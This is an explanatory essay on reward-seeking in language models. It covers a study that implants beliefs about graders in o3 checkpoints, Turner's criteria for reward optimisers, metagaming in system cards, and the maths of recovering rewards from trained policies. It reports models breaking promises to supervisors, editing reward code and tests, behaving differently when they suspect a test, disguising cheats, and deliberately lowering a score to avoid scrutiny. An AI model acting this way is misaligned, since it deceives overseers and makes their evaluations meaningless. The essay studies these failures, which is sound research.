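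Both would be specification gaming whatever the motive, but reward-seeking depends on what guides the behaviour. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the degree to which a model represents its grader and conditions its behaviour on what it believes the grader rewards. The paper also counts a test after training, or a monitor watching a released model, as a grader. Turner's reward optimiser is an agent that prefers reward to completing the task.

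Specification gaming, reward-seeking and being a reward optimiser don't imply one another. A model that has learned to mark every difficult test as "skip" is gaming the specification even if it never considers the grader. If it cheats only on problems it can't solve, and would rather solve them, it isn't a reward optimiser either. A model that works out what a sound grader rewards, and then solves the problem properly, is reward-seeking without gaming the specification. It need not be a reward optimiser, since it might follow the grader's criteria on questions of style and still refuse to abandon the task for a higher score. The robot that pressed its button out of habit could be a reward optimiser without being reward-seeking. A reward optimiser that can't fool its grader will do the task honestly rather than game the specification, because nothing else earns reward.

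### Tampering with the reward function

The best-known early experiment tested for the most literal kind of reward optimisation. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Denison and colleagues at Anthropic trained a Claude model on a series of tasks that it could game in increasingly serious ways, starting with flattery and ending with altering a checklist to make unfinished work look finished. They then gave it a task in which it could edit the code that computed its own reward, an option it had never had in training.

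The model very rarely edited the code. Turner cites 8 cases in 33,000 trials, while the paper reports 45 in 32,768, including 7 in which the model also changed the tests that would have exposed the edit. Even the higher figure is only about 0.14%, even though every earlier stage of training had rewarded gaming. Turner takes the result as support for his prediction that trained systems won't primarily optimise their reward signal.

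But a model can pursue reward without rewriting the code that computes it, by choosing ordinary actions because it predicts they will score well. Turner acknowledged in 2025 that there was no experimental data on whether models do this. He knew of no reliable way to test why a model had taken an action, since different motives can produce the same behaviour.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

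Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, published such a test in July 2026. They reasoned that if a model is guided by what the grader rewards, its behaviour should change when its beliefs about the grader change. To change these beliefs, they used *synthetic document finetuning*, which trains a model on invented articles, memos and transcripts that treat some claim as true. The model then tends to answer and act as if the claim were true, even when the prompt doesn't mention it.

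Implanting a single belief would give ambiguous evidence about whether a model seeks reward. Python programmers can build a list with an explicit loop or with a one-line expression called a comprehension. Suppose a model reads thousands of documents in which OpenAI's code grader rewards comprehensions, and then writes more comprehensions. It may want to satisfy the grader, or it may have inferred that users want comprehensions and be trying to serve them, which Højmark and colleagues call *belief transfer*. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account by the same group, adds that the documents may just have brought comprehensions to mind.

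The researchers' first attempt at a measurement failed because of belief transfer. They had trained some models to please a particular authority, but the models' coding style changed by about the same amount whichever authority the documents described. One model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law favoured comprehensions, reasoned that the leadership must endorse EU law, and switched to comprehensions.

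Højmark and colleagues therefore trained two copies of each model. One copy reads that the grader prefers comprehensions and that some other authority prefers loops, and the other copy reads the reverse. A model that only has comprehensions on its mind should write about equally many in both copies. If the first copy writes far more of them than the second, the model is following the grader rather than the other authority. They call the difference the contrastive gap, and usually measure it in log-odds:

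gap = logit(rate when the grader prefers the feature) − logit(rate when the other authority prefers it)

where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)). A difference in percentage points would make shifts near 0% or 100% look small, because a rate that starts at 95% can rise by only five points.

The grader's preferences conflicted with those of OpenAI's leadership and "LLM users", meaning programmers worldwide who use AI assistants, and with a fictional EU law that served as a control. Besides comprehensions, the documents covered single or double quotation marks and two ways of handling errors. None of these choices makes a program more correct, so a model has little reason to favour one unless it is trying to please someone. About 4,600 documents described each authority's preference. They never described how an AI system responded, because the model could have imitated the response.

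### Models with known loyalties

To check the method on models whose goals they knew, Højmark and colleagues finetuned three copies of gpt-oss-120b to please different authorities, namely the grader, the users and OpenAI's leadership. To make the training data for each copy, they told the original model to act on that authority's behalf, kept the responses that did so, and rewrote the reasoning so that pleasing the authority looked like the model's own goal.

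On short Python problems, each model followed the authority it was trained to please. When the grader's preferences conflicted with users', for instance, the grader-pleasing model's rate of comprehensions differed by 81 percentage points between its two copies. But on the three other sets of coding tasks, the user-pleasing model slightly favoured the grader. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to the model rather than the method. The original gpt-oss-120b already favoured the grader, and the user-pleasing model had learned its intended preference least well. Training had still shifted it towards users compared with the original.

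This makes the measurement more useful for comparing versions of a model than for establishing whom a single version serves. If documents about graders are more convincing than documents about users, every gap will be somewhat too large. But that can't easily explain why the gap is larger in one version than in another, unless training changed how believable the model found the documents. To check this, Højmark and colleagues asked early and late versions of o3 to rate the documents' realism out of 20. The later version's ratings were less than one point lower, and the drop was similar for every authority. The researchers regard this as weak evidence, because a model's stated rating may not match how much it absorbs in training.

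### What changed during o3's training

The main experiment used four checkpoints, or saved versions, from a reinforcement learning run in the development of o3. The run was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training. Højmark and colleagues finetuned each checkpoint 36 times to cover every combination of authority pair, coding feature and direction, and tested the resulting models on 14 sets of coding tasks.

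On average, the gap in favour of the grader rose from the early checkpoint to the late one, whichever of the three other authorities opposed it. The estimated probability of a rise rounded to 1.000 in all three cases. Gaps between the other authorities changed much less, although the one between users and EU law probably rose slightly. The increase in the grader's favour varied by task. It was clear on short Python problems, but the evidence for it was weak on a set of ordinary programming exercises. On tasks that combined coding with an ethical dilemma, the gap between grader and users probably shrank.

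Coding style has no moral weight, so Højmark and colleagues ran a second experiment on honesty. One copy of each checkpoint read that the grader rewarded completing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty, and the other copy read the reverse. Both then faced a coding task that required a restricted file-editing tool. A supervisor would grant access only if the model promised never to use the tool, so it had to break its promise to finish the task. About 300 trials per condition gave these rates of broken promises:

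| Checkpoint | Grader rewards task completion | Grader rewards honesty | Difference | Log-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points | 0.75 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points | 4.2 |

The late checkpoint's odds of breaking the promise were 87 to 13 under one belief and 9 to 91 under the other. The ratio between those odds was about 68 (natural logarithm 4.2), compared with only about 2.1 for the early checkpoint. In one transcript, which the researchers picked as a clear example, the late checkpoint recalled that the leadership treated broken commitments as failures. It then reasoned that the grader would run unit tests and mark an honest refusal as a fail. It wrote, "This is explicit deception: a broken promise with the supervisor," just before making the promise and breaking it.

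The late checkpoint was already breaking its promise at about the same 87% rate before it read any documents, and coming to believe that the grader wanted task completion did not change the rate. Most of the difference between the two copies arose because the other copy became mostly honest after learning that the grader rewarded honesty, even though it had also learned that the leadership wanted the task done. Both sets of documents lowered the early checkpoint's rate well below its starting level. Højmark and colleagues suspect that so much text about honesty encourages honesty whatever the grader wants. They also wrote the documents around situations similar to the test, so the model had less to work out than in the coding-style experiment. A second test, in which the model had to decide whether to falsify regulatory reports, showed the same pattern.

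### Models trained to cheat

Redwood Research supplied two more models for testing, versions of gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 that had learned to cheat on coding tasks. Højmark and colleagues had not helped train either one. For comprehensions on short Python problems, the average gap in favour of the grader rose from 33 percentage points in the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 in the version that cheated, and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. Redwood's researchers had independently judged that gpt-oss-120b had absorbed the training more deeply than Kimi K2.5 and reasoned more openly about reward.

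The documents concerned quotation marks and loops, not the exploits these models had learned. A larger gap therefore suggests that training to cheat had made the models more responsive to graders in general, besides teaching them particular exploits. Some of what they learned still looks like habit. In one follow-up test, the cheating gpt-oss-120b gave no usable answer in 23 of 96 cases when asked plain questions about the documents. It had often tried to look up the answer in a code repository or on the web, although it had access to neither.

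### Could something else explain the rise?

The late o3 checkpoint mentioned the documents' contents in its reasoning more often than the early one did. On ten of the task sets, the rate among the longest reasoning passages was about 11% for the late checkpoint and 1% for the early one. The larger gap might therefore reflect better recall rather than a stronger inclination to please the grader.

Højmark and colleagues tested this by keeping only the responses in which the model correctly recalled an authority's preference. The gap with the grader still rose, with a probability of at least 0.997 for each opponent. However, the filter kept at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's responses on any of the ten sets. Direct questions were more reassuring, because every checkpoint could say almost perfectly what the grader wanted. The gap also rose when the researchers compared passages of similar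 length or used percentage points instead of log-odds.

The models often mentioned the grader's preferences, but almost never what users or the leadership wanted or what EU law required. In another of the published transcripts, the late checkpoint remembers that graders reward single quotes, doesn't mention that the leadership wants double ones, and uses single quotes. As far as its reasoning shows, it thought only of the grader and didn't weigh the two authorities against each other. This still counts as reward-seeking under the definition, which requires only that beliefs about the grader guide behaviour. But it is weaker evidence that the model would knowingly act against its developers than the transcript about the broken promise, in which the model remembered both sides and chose the grader. That transcript, however, is a single selected case.

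The measurement has other limits, most of which Højmark and colleagues list themselves:

- The result comes from one training run of one family of models, and mostly from short programming tasks.
- Other influences might outweigh the grader. They did not test OpenAI's Model Spec, for example, which sets out how its models should behave.
- Finetuning may change more than the intended beliefs, and they didn't compare the models broadly before and after.
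- If a new model showed no gap, this could mean either that it wasn't reward-seeking or that the documents hadn't worked.
- Each reported rate comes from a single finetuning run. Five repeats of one setting on a smaller model agreed to within four percentage points at the end of training, but they used an older recipe and largely the same documents.

More capable models may also learn to recognise implanted beliefs. Højmark and colleagues searched about 80,000 responses for signs of suspicion and found one, from a model trained to cheat, but a search like this misses any doubts that a model doesn't write down.

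### When the conflict is in the prompt

Describing the conflict in the prompt would take far fewer resources than finetuning. Højmark and colleagues tried this too, and both the early and late o3 checkpoints shifted towards the grader. But the gaps didn't grow with training, and under some prompts the early checkpoint's were larger. Five other prompt-based tests were no clearer. The early checkpoint scored higher on two, the late one scored higher on two, and they tied on the fifth.

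Their explanation is that the late checkpoint more often considered whether it was being tested. In one case they cite, it first noted that the grader's preference would decide its score. It then speculated that the test might be checking whether it would obey OpenAI even if that lowered its grade, and used the style the leadership preferred. The late checkpoint also followed instructions less well in general, which would shrink its gaps whatever its motives.

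This is plausible, but the argument is partly circular. Højmark and colleagues expected reward-seeking to rise, and they treat the prompt-based tests as faulty partly because those tests did not show a rise. The document-based tests did show one on the same checkpoints. They trust the document-based tests more because nothing in the test prompt reveals the conflict, and the controls with other authorities support this. A test by an independent group, using a different way of changing beliefs, would provide a stronger check.

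GPT-5.5, a later OpenAI model that had been through safety training, was especially sensitive to wording. When the conflict appeared in the user's message, the model favoured the grader over users by 40 points and over the leadership by 19. Adding one short line that hinted at a hidden test made it slightly favour users and the leadership over the grader.

### Reasoning about graders

OpenAI uses *metagaming* to mean reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the scenario a task presents. OpenAI researchers found that metagaming on alignment tests, capability tests and games increased during o3's training run. They think training is likely to produce metagaming because it is useful in so many situations.

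Metagaming doesn't have to lead to reward-seeking, because a model can think about the grader and then ignore it. A model can also seek reward without metagaming if the grader is part of the scenario it was given. For example, if the prompt states how the work will be scored, the model can try to score well without considering anything outside the scenario.

On tests meant to bring out reward-seeking, the early and late o3 checkpoints wrote about satisfying a grader in 30–32% of transcripts. A model that read the transcripts rated the grader as the reason for the final action in 39–42% of them. Neither figure rose clearly during training. When the checkpoints could run commands, they searched for grading scripts or answer keys in about a quarter to a third of trials, and the late checkpoint did so more often. Finding a grading script doesn't show that a checkpoint intended to cheat, since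 a programmer exploring an unfamiliar project might open the same file.

Written reasoning can also misrepresent what drives a model. In a second experiment, Khursheed and colleagues rewarded models for answering harmful requests disguised as mathematics problems. Some of the models had first learned a written constitution that forbade helping with serious harm. By the end of training, these models answered about as often as the original gpt-oss-20b trained on the same reward. But in 92% of their harmful answers, they argued in their reasoning that the rules didn't apply, for example because a home-made blade was "just a small weapon". The original model argued this way in only 34%. The reasons the models gave depended on their earlier training, even though the same reward had taught them the same behaviour.

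### Evidence from inside the models

Some of the evidence comes from models' activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes text, rather than from what models write. Anthropic's system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models, describe attempts to detect thoughts about graders in these activations. For Claude Opus 4.8, released in May 2026, a monitor found signs of grader awareness in around 5% of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt didn't mention grading and the model never wrote about it. For Claude Fable 5, a month later, simple classifiers trained on the activations could distinguish environments that were easy to exploit from those that weren't. Højmark and colleagues, who summarise both results, add that this distinction grew during training.

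Anthropic's researchers also altered Fable 5's activations to suppress its representation of the grader. The model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell. Christiano's objection to Turner left open whether thinking about the grader earns a policy more reward. In these environments it apparently did, so training would tend to strengthen such thoughts. But altering activations can also harm a model's performance in unrelated ways, which might explain part of the fall in reward.

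Suppressing grader awareness changed the model's behaviour in mostly superficial ways. The model became less likely to show certain habits of style and presentation that graders encourage, and Anthropic saw no serious increase in misbehaviour. The representations were also less active when people used the model than in the relevant training environments. In most cases, the awareness seemed to be a passive belief that someone would grade the work. In others, the evidence suggested that the model was deliberately trying to satisfy the grader it assumed was there.

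### Newer OpenAI models

According to the news site Forkast, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 Sol reports more written metagaming in that model than in GPT-5.5. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra metagamed more than GPT-5.6 Sol on some tests and less on others. Astra's rate of metagaming rose slightly during training, by an amount that varied between sets of tasks.

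The card also introduces a narrower category, *oversight gaming*, in which a model acts on its reasoning about oversight in a way that makes a test result less meaningful. One test gives the model a very hard hacking problem and plants a vulnerable server nearby that it has no permission to attack. If the model leaves the server alone because it recognised the trap, its restraint is poor evidence of how it would treat a real server. Another model judges such cases by reading the tested model's reasoning, and OpenAI cautions that this can't establish what caused the behaviour.

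Written reasoning is also becoming less reliable as evidence. When OpenAI told models to write their reasoning in an unusual way, such as alternating capital and small letters, Astra complied in 60.9% of passages of about 1,000 tokens, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also tends to write shorter reasoning. On impossible coding tasks, it often described a cheat as ordinary reorganisation of the code, while Sol was more open about bypassing the constraint. If a future model wrote less about graders, it might be thinking about them less or only writing about them less. Comparing a model's behaviour under opposite implanted beliefs would avoid this problem, but the model might still recognise that the beliefs were implanted.

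### Turner's conditions for being wrong

Turner's published conditions cover two predictions, the first being that ordinary training will not spontaneously produce a reward optimiser. A counterexample to this prediction must appear in a peer-reviewed paper, a major laboratory's technical report or a credible replication, and must meet three further conditions. The o3 study meets the publication condition because it is a joint report from OpenAI and Apollo Research.

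**Choosing reward over the task.** Given a clear choice between getting the reward and doing the task, the system must choose the reward more than 70% of the time, across diverse tasks. The coding-style experiments don't offer this choice, because a program with either kind of quotation marks completes the task. The 87% of trials in which the late checkpoint broke its promise don't offer it either, because the checkpoint believed that the grader rewarded finishing the task.

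The results under the opposite belief come closer to meeting Turner's test. When the late checkpoint believed that the grader rewarded honesty, it kept its promise in about 91% of trials, even though breaking it would have given it a chance to finish the task. That rate is above Turner's threshold and looks like a preference for reward over the task. But an honest model would also keep its promise, and the documents had made honesty more prominent. Two tests about honesty are also not a diverse range of tasks. On the wider set of tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, the grader accounted for the model's final action in only about 40% of transcripts.

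**Ordinary training.** The behaviour must come from standard reinforcement learning, without instructions to maximise reward or finetuning on examples of doing so. The o3 run seems to meet this condition. Højmark and colleagues finetuned the checkpoints afterwards, but on descriptions of what graders reward, not on examples of a model acting on those descriptions. Checkpoints from the start and end of the run were finetuned on the same documents, so the increase between them also suggests that the run produced the behaviour.

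**Interfering with the reward signal.** The system must try to influence the reward itself, for example by tampering with the reward function or deceiving whatever assigns the reward. Neither using quotation marks that the grader rewards nor reading a grading script meets this condition. In the promise experiment, the model deceived a supervisor but expected unit tests to decide its score. The Redwood models come closer, because they learned to edit the files containing the tests that scored them. Whether this is tampering or specification gaming depends on whether the test files count as part of the grader, a difficulty that also arose with the AI that changed its timer. The Claude model that rewrote its reward code met this condition, but far too rarely to reach the 70% threshold.

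Højmark and colleagues also cite an incident from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos. The model gained access to the correct answers without permission, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". It gave up some of its score to deceive anyone who might examine its work, which would be odd for a pure reward maximiser unless it expected to lose more by being caught.

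None of these results meets all three conditions, so Turner's first prediction still stands. His second, about where a reward optimiser would come from, can fail only if the first does. Refuting it would also require reproducing the behaviour in a model trained on no text about AI, showing that the behaviour persists after stereotypes about badly behaved AI are removed, or tracing it to reinforcement learning alone. The o3 study can't provide this evidence, because its method relies on models that have already learned what graders are.

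However, a model could fall well short of Turner's demanding conditions and still cause the problem that worries Højmark and colleagues. A model that behaves honestly when it believes the grader rewards honesty will pass an honesty test if it assumes that someone is grading it. The result can mislead its developers even if the model hasn't tampered with anything.

### What the o3 result covers

The study's results describe the effects of capabilities training before any safety training. Developers don't normally release a model at that stage, so the released o3 may have behaved differently. There is some evidence that safety training doesn't remove the tendency. The released gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI had trained for safety, already had a 33-point gap in favour of the grader. OpenAI has also seen reasoning about reward increase when it gave safety-trained models further capabilities training,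 though it didn't investigate this in depth.

Safety training that uses reinforcement learning also has a grader, so a reward-seeking model can score well by learning what that grader rewards. The training might then change the model's beliefs about what earns reward in certain situations but leave its tendency to follow graders intact. In earlier work with OpenAI, Apollo found that training against deceptive behaviour generalised less well when the model was more aware of its graders. Højmark and colleagues call this preliminary support for the idea.

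The study also doesn't distinguish a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake from one that uses approval to get something else, such as avoiding modification. Both do what they believe the grader rewards as long as it is watching. Turner's original claim concerned only the first kind, so a gap of any size is compatible with it if the model wants approval only as a means. The gap might also arise because a model treats the grader's standard as the definition of doing the task well, without caring about scores at all. A commenter on Turner's later essay suggested something similar about o3.

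These possibilities lead to different behaviour when a score has no consequences. A model that wants approval as a means to something else would have no reason to please a grader that can no longer affect it, while a model that values approval for its own sake would still try to please the grader. A model that sees the grader's standard as part of the task might also keep following that standard. Højmark and colleagues changed what their models believed the grader rewarded, but not whether the models believed the score mattered. The same method could test this with documents describing a grader whose scores nobody uses.

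## What does inverting a trained policy recover?

Højmark and colleagues changed what a model believed about its grader and watched how its behaviour changed. Researchers can also leave a trained policy as it is and calculate which reward function would account for its output probabilities, which is a form of inverse reinforcement learning. For a language model trained with a KL penalty, a single line of algebra gives this function, but it equals the training reward only under conditions that real training often fails to meet.

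### The best policy under a KL penalty

For each prompt x, exactly one policy maximises the RLHF objective, expected reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference policy):

π\*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Here π_ref is the reference policy, r is the training reward, and Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, substitute this formula into the objective, which then becomes

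β × log Z(x) − β × KL(policy ‖ π\*)

The first term doesn't depend on the policy. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two policies are identical, so the maximum is at π\*.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, take this known result and solve it for the reward:

r(x, y) = β × log(π\*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β × log Z(x)

Anyone who can run both models can calculate a response's log-ratio by adding up the log-probabilities of its tokens under each model and subtracting one total from the other. Nobody can calculate Z(x) exactly for a real language model, because it is a sum over every possible response. But Z(x) is the same for every response to a given prompt, so it cancels in a comparison of two responses to that prompt.

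Suppose a prompt has three possible responses and β is 1:

| Response | Reference probability | Training reward | Probability under the best policy | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | 0 | 0.18 | −1.03 |
| Second | 0.3 | 1 | 0.29 | −0.03 |
| Third | 0.2 | 2 | 0.53 | 0.97 |

Multiplying the reference probabilities by exp(0), exp(1) and exp(2) gives 0.5, 0.82 and 1.48. Their sum, Z, is 2.79, and dividing each by Z gives the best policy. Each log-ratio is the training reward minus the logarithm of Z, which is 1.03.

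The best policy has an average reward of 1.35 and a KL penalty of 0.32, for a net of 1.03. A policy that always gave the third response would have a reward of 2 but a penalty of 1.61, for a net of 0.39. The reference policy has an average reward of 0.7 and no penalty.

If the grader had added 1,000 points to the score of every response to this prompt, the best policy would have been the same. The log-ratios therefore show which responses to a prompt the grader scored higher and by how much, but not whether it gave higher scores on one prompt than on another.

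### The implicit reward of direct preference optimisation

Rafailov and colleagues used the identity to train models without reinforcement learning. Ordinary RLHF trains the reward model on people's comparisons of responses. It assumes the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a person prefers one response to another depends only on the difference between their rewards. If the difference is 1, people prefer the higher-reward response 73% of the time. Z(x) is the same for both responses, so it cancels in the difference, and the log-ratio can replace the reward.

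Direct preference optimisation (DPO) therefore adjusts the policy until its log-ratios predict people's choices. Each update makes the preferred response more likely and the rejected one less likely, and the step is larger when the log-ratios rank the rejected response higher. Training requires no separate reward model and no new responses from the policy. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the formula linking reward to the best policy as the method's key idea.

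Rafailov and colleagues call β × log(π / π_ref) the reward "implicitly defined" by the two models. They prove that, under mild assumptions, every reward function that fits the preference model differs from one of this form only by an amount that depends only on the prompt.

*Direct Preference Optimization* calls a language model "secretly a reward model" in its subtitle, which is true in a limited sense. The implicit reward measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the reference policy's, and no grader assigned it. It exists at every stage of training, and at the start, when the two policies are identical, it is zero for every response. It matches people's preferences only as well as training has made it match.

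### When the log-ratio equals the training reward

With a model trained by reinforcement learning, a grader did assign rewards, and an observer may want those numbers back. Up to a constant for each prompt, the log-ratio returns them exactly if:

1. training reached the best policy for that prompt;
2. the observer knows β and the reference policy;
3. the algorithm optimised the objective above and not some other one.

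Suppose engineers stop training early, when the three responses have probabilities of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. The log-ratios are then −0.51, 0 and 0.69, so the gaps between neighbouring responses are 0.51 and 0.69, although both should be 1. A different β would multiply both gaps by the same number, so no choice of β can make them equal. The observer can't detect the error from the probabilities either, because this policy is exactly the best one for rewards of 0, 0.51 and 1.20. Every policy that gives each response some probability is the best policy for some reward function in this sense, so a good fit alone can't show that the recovered reward is the training reward.

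The policy-gradient update shows roughly how early stopping distorts the result. If each response has its own logit, the average first update changes each logit in proportion to the response's probability times the difference between its reward and the average reward of 0.7. The changes are in the ratio −0.35 to 0.09 to 0.26, so the recovered reward gaps between successive responses are in the ratio 0.44 to 0.17. The true gaps are equal, but an observer would conclude that the second response was much better than the first and only slightly worse than the third, because the first response came up more often.

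The distortion can be far worse for rare responses. In the earlier example, A and B each started at 50%, and C had a reward of 100 but a probability of one in a million. With β at 1, the best policy would give C almost every time, because exp(100) far outweighs C's low starting probability. Suppose the observer instead inverts the policy after the first update in favour of A. A KL penalty would not have affected that update, since the policy had not yet moved away from the reference. The log-ratios are 0.38 for A, −0.12 for C and −0.62 for B, so the recovered reward for C is half a point below A's, although its true reward is 99 points higher.

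Experiments suggest that real training stops short of the optimum. Rafailov and colleagues trained GPT-2-large, an early language model, to write positive film reviews, with a classifier's score as the true reward. At any given KL divergence from the reference policy, DPO earned more reward than PPO, even when PPO trained directly on the classifier's scores. DPO and PPO have the same optimum, so the PPO runs cannot have reached it. The model was small and Rafailov and colleagues were promoting DPO, but the result shows that training on the right objective does not guarantee reaching its best policy.

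The objective also averages only over the prompts used in training. It does not push the policy towards π\* on prompts unlike those, so the log-ratio there reflects how changes learned on the training prompts carried over. Similarly, the CoinRun agent carried over behaviour from its training levels to levels where the coin had moved.

### Not knowing β or the reference policy

An observer who assumes the wrong β gets only the scale wrong. If β was 1 and the observer assumes 2, every inferred gap is twice its true size, but the ranking and the relative sizes of the gaps are correct.

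A mistake about the reference policy distorts the recovered reward more. Suppose the observer of the three responses has the best policy but wrongly assumes that the reference policy gave each response a probability of one third. The recovered gaps are then 0.49 and 0.59, because the observer has attributed part of the reference policy's bias to the reward. This could easily happen in practice, because engineers usually finetune a language model on example responses before RLHF, and the finetuned model is the reference policy. If an auditor has only the original pretrained model to use as the reference, the recovered reward will include everything that the finetuning changed.

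*IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) proposes an audit method that assumes the trained model has the form of π\*. The paper acknowledges that many reward functions can produce the same policy.

### When the algorithm optimises something else

Without a KL penalty, the optimal policy gives only the response with the highest reward, or several if they tie, and the log-ratios of all the others go to minus infinity. An observer could learn which response was best, but not how much worse the second-best was. A real run stops before reaching this optimum, so the gaps between its log-ratios partly reflect how long training lasted.

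GRPO is a less obvious case, because it has a penalty that engineers designed as an estimate of the KL divergence. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, worked out where the original algorithm would settle, leaving clipping aside. The result is not the exponential formula but

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) / (1 − a(y) / β)

where a(y) is the average advantage of response y when GRPO compares it with others drawn from the same policy. The exponential disappears because the penalty's gradient turns out to be that of the KL divergence with the two policies swapped.

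GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards in its group. In a group of two, this makes the advantage +1 for the better response and −1 for the worse one, however large the difference in reward. With groups of two, training on rewards of 0, 1 and 2 would therefore lead to the same policy as training on rewards of 0, 1 and 100.

Suppose there are two possible answers, GRPO compares them in pairs, and β is 0.5. If the reference policy gives the better answer half the time, then under the formula the trained policy gives it 81% of the time. An observer who applied the RLHF identity would recover a reward gap of 0.72. If the reference policy gives the better answer only 10% of the time, the trained policy gives it 59% of the time, and the recovered gap is 1.27. The training rewards could be the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the reference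 policy.

An observer who knows that GRPO produced the policy can invert the right formula instead. For very large groups, rearranging Vojnovic and Yun's result gives

(reward − average reward) / standard deviation of reward = β × (1 − π_ref(y | x) / π(y | x))

Inverting a policy trained with GRPO recovers the relative sizes of the reward gaps between responses to the same prompt. But GRPO removes the scale of the rewards separately for each prompt, so an observer can't tell whether a gap on one prompt was larger than a gap on another, as they could under the RLHF objective.

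Vojnovic and Yun also show that the identity applies if the algorithm reweights the penalty to make it a true KL divergence and stops dividing by the standard deviation. An auditor needs these details of the training algorithm to know which formula to invert.

### What stays hidden when a task has many steps

So far, each episode has consisted of one response with one reward. In a task with many steps, several reward functions can lead to the same policy, even if the observer knows everything about how training worked. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) identifies exactly which reward functions lead to the same policy.

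They considered two common models of how behaviour depends on reward. A *Boltzmann-rational* agent chooses each action with a probability that rises exponentially with the best return available after it. A *maximum causal entropy* agent maximises its return plus a bonus for choosing actions at random. Apart from a constant, this bonus is the same as a KL penalty for diverging from a reference policy that chooses every action equally often, so the second model is a many-step version of the RLHF objective.

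Skalse and colleagues proved that the complete policy of either kind of agent determines its reward function up to exactly two transformations. This ambiguity remains even if the observer knows how the environment works, how strongly the agent discounts later rewards and how random its choices are.

**Potential shaping.** Suppose a robot carries a can from a pile through a doorway to a bin. Its only reward is 1 for reaching the bin, and its discount factor is 0.9. Potential shaping creates a new reward function by giving the doorway a "potential" of 0.5. The new function adds 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 whenever the robot enters the doorway and subtracts 0.5 whenever it leaves.

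Starting from the pile, the trip to the bin originally had a return of 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. Under the new reward function, its return is 0.45 + 0.9 × 0.5, which is also 0.9. Going to the doorway and back gains 0.45 and then loses 0.9 × 0.5, for a total of zero. The robot behaves identically under both reward functions, although the second appears to make doorways worth visiting. In general, the transformation adds γ × Φ(next state) − Φ(current state) to the reward, where γ is the discount factor and Φ is the potential of a state, which can be any number except that it must be zero where the episode ends.

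When a task has only one step, potential shaping just subtracts a constant for each prompt, the same ambiguity as in the log-ratio identity. If an observer treats each token of a response as a separate action, potential shaping can also move reward from one token to another. Without discounting, the total reward for the complete response still changes only by a constant for each prompt.

*From r to Q* (2024) proves that, when text is generated token by token, each reward function corresponds to exactly one optimal Q-function, which gives the best return available after each token. An observer who knew that function could work out the reward for every token. But the policy's probabilities depend only on how much better one token is than another at the same point, so an observer can't use them to distinguish rewards that differ only by shaping.

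**Successor-state redistribution.** Suppose the robot throws the can instead, and 80% of throws land in the bin. Three reward functions all give a throw an average reward of 0.8:

| Reward function | Can lands in the bin | Can lands on the floor |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for hitting | 1 | 0 |
| Reward for throwing | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Reward for missing | 0 | 4 |

The robot chooses before it knows where the can will land, so only the average reward across the possible landing spots affects its choice. No number of recorded throws could show whether the robot was trained to hit the bin or to miss it.

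This ambiguity disappears if the reward can depend only on the situation and the action. It also doesn't arise when a language model just writes text, since adding a token to a text has only one possible result. It does arise for an agent that runs commands or searches the web, since the same action can have different results.

### Using a recovered reward somewhere else

Neither transformation matters as long as the task stays the same. Skalse and Abate (2024) show in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that if the observer has the right model of behaviour, every reward function that fits the policy ranks all possible policies in the same order in that environment. The observer can therefore use any of these reward functions to tell which of two policies scores higher under the original reward.

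If engineers give the throwing robot an arm that never misses, a throw is worth 1 under the reward for hitting and 0 under the reward for missing, though the two rewards were indistinguishable with the old arm. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that, for any action whose consequences differ between the old and new environments, the recovered reward could have any average value in the new environment and still fit the old behaviour perfectly.

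A small change in the discount factor can have a similar effect. If the doorway has a potential of 20 instead of 0.5, the reward is 18 for entering the doorway, −2 for each step spent waiting there and −19 for going on to the bin. With a discount factor of 0.9, going to the bin still has a return of 0.9, and waiting in the doorway forever has a return of zero. But if engineers train a new robot on this reward function with a discount factor of 0.89, going to the bin has a return of 1.09 and waiting has a return of 1.82, so the new robot's best policy is to stay in the doorway.

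These results matter more to an auditor than the guarantee for a fixed environment, because an auditor usually wants to know what a model will do in situations the audit didn't cover. The problem also goes beyond the one in CoinRun, where the observer had seen too few kinds of level. Even if the observer knows what the agent does in every state of the original environment, the inferred reward can be wrong in a slightly different environment.

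### When the assumed link between reward and behaviour is wrong

*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) examines how far the recovered reward can be from the true one if the observer's assumption about how behaviour depends on reward is slightly wrong. It measures this with a distance that is 0 if two reward functions rank all policies in the same order, 1 if they rank them in opposite orders, and about 0.5 if they are unrelated.

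It is harmless for an observer to misjudge how random the agent's choices are, which means using the wrong β. This only rescales the inferred reward, so the distance stays at 0. In their longer paper, Skalse and Abate show that this is the only mistake that is harmless under both the Boltzmann-rational and the maximum causal entropy models if the observer needs the full ranking of policies.

The Boltzmann-rational model works under much weaker conditions if the observer only wants to know which policies are best. The agent then only has to take every action with some probability and take the best actions most often. But a policy that has never tried its best option, like the one that almost never gives response C, does not meet even this condition.

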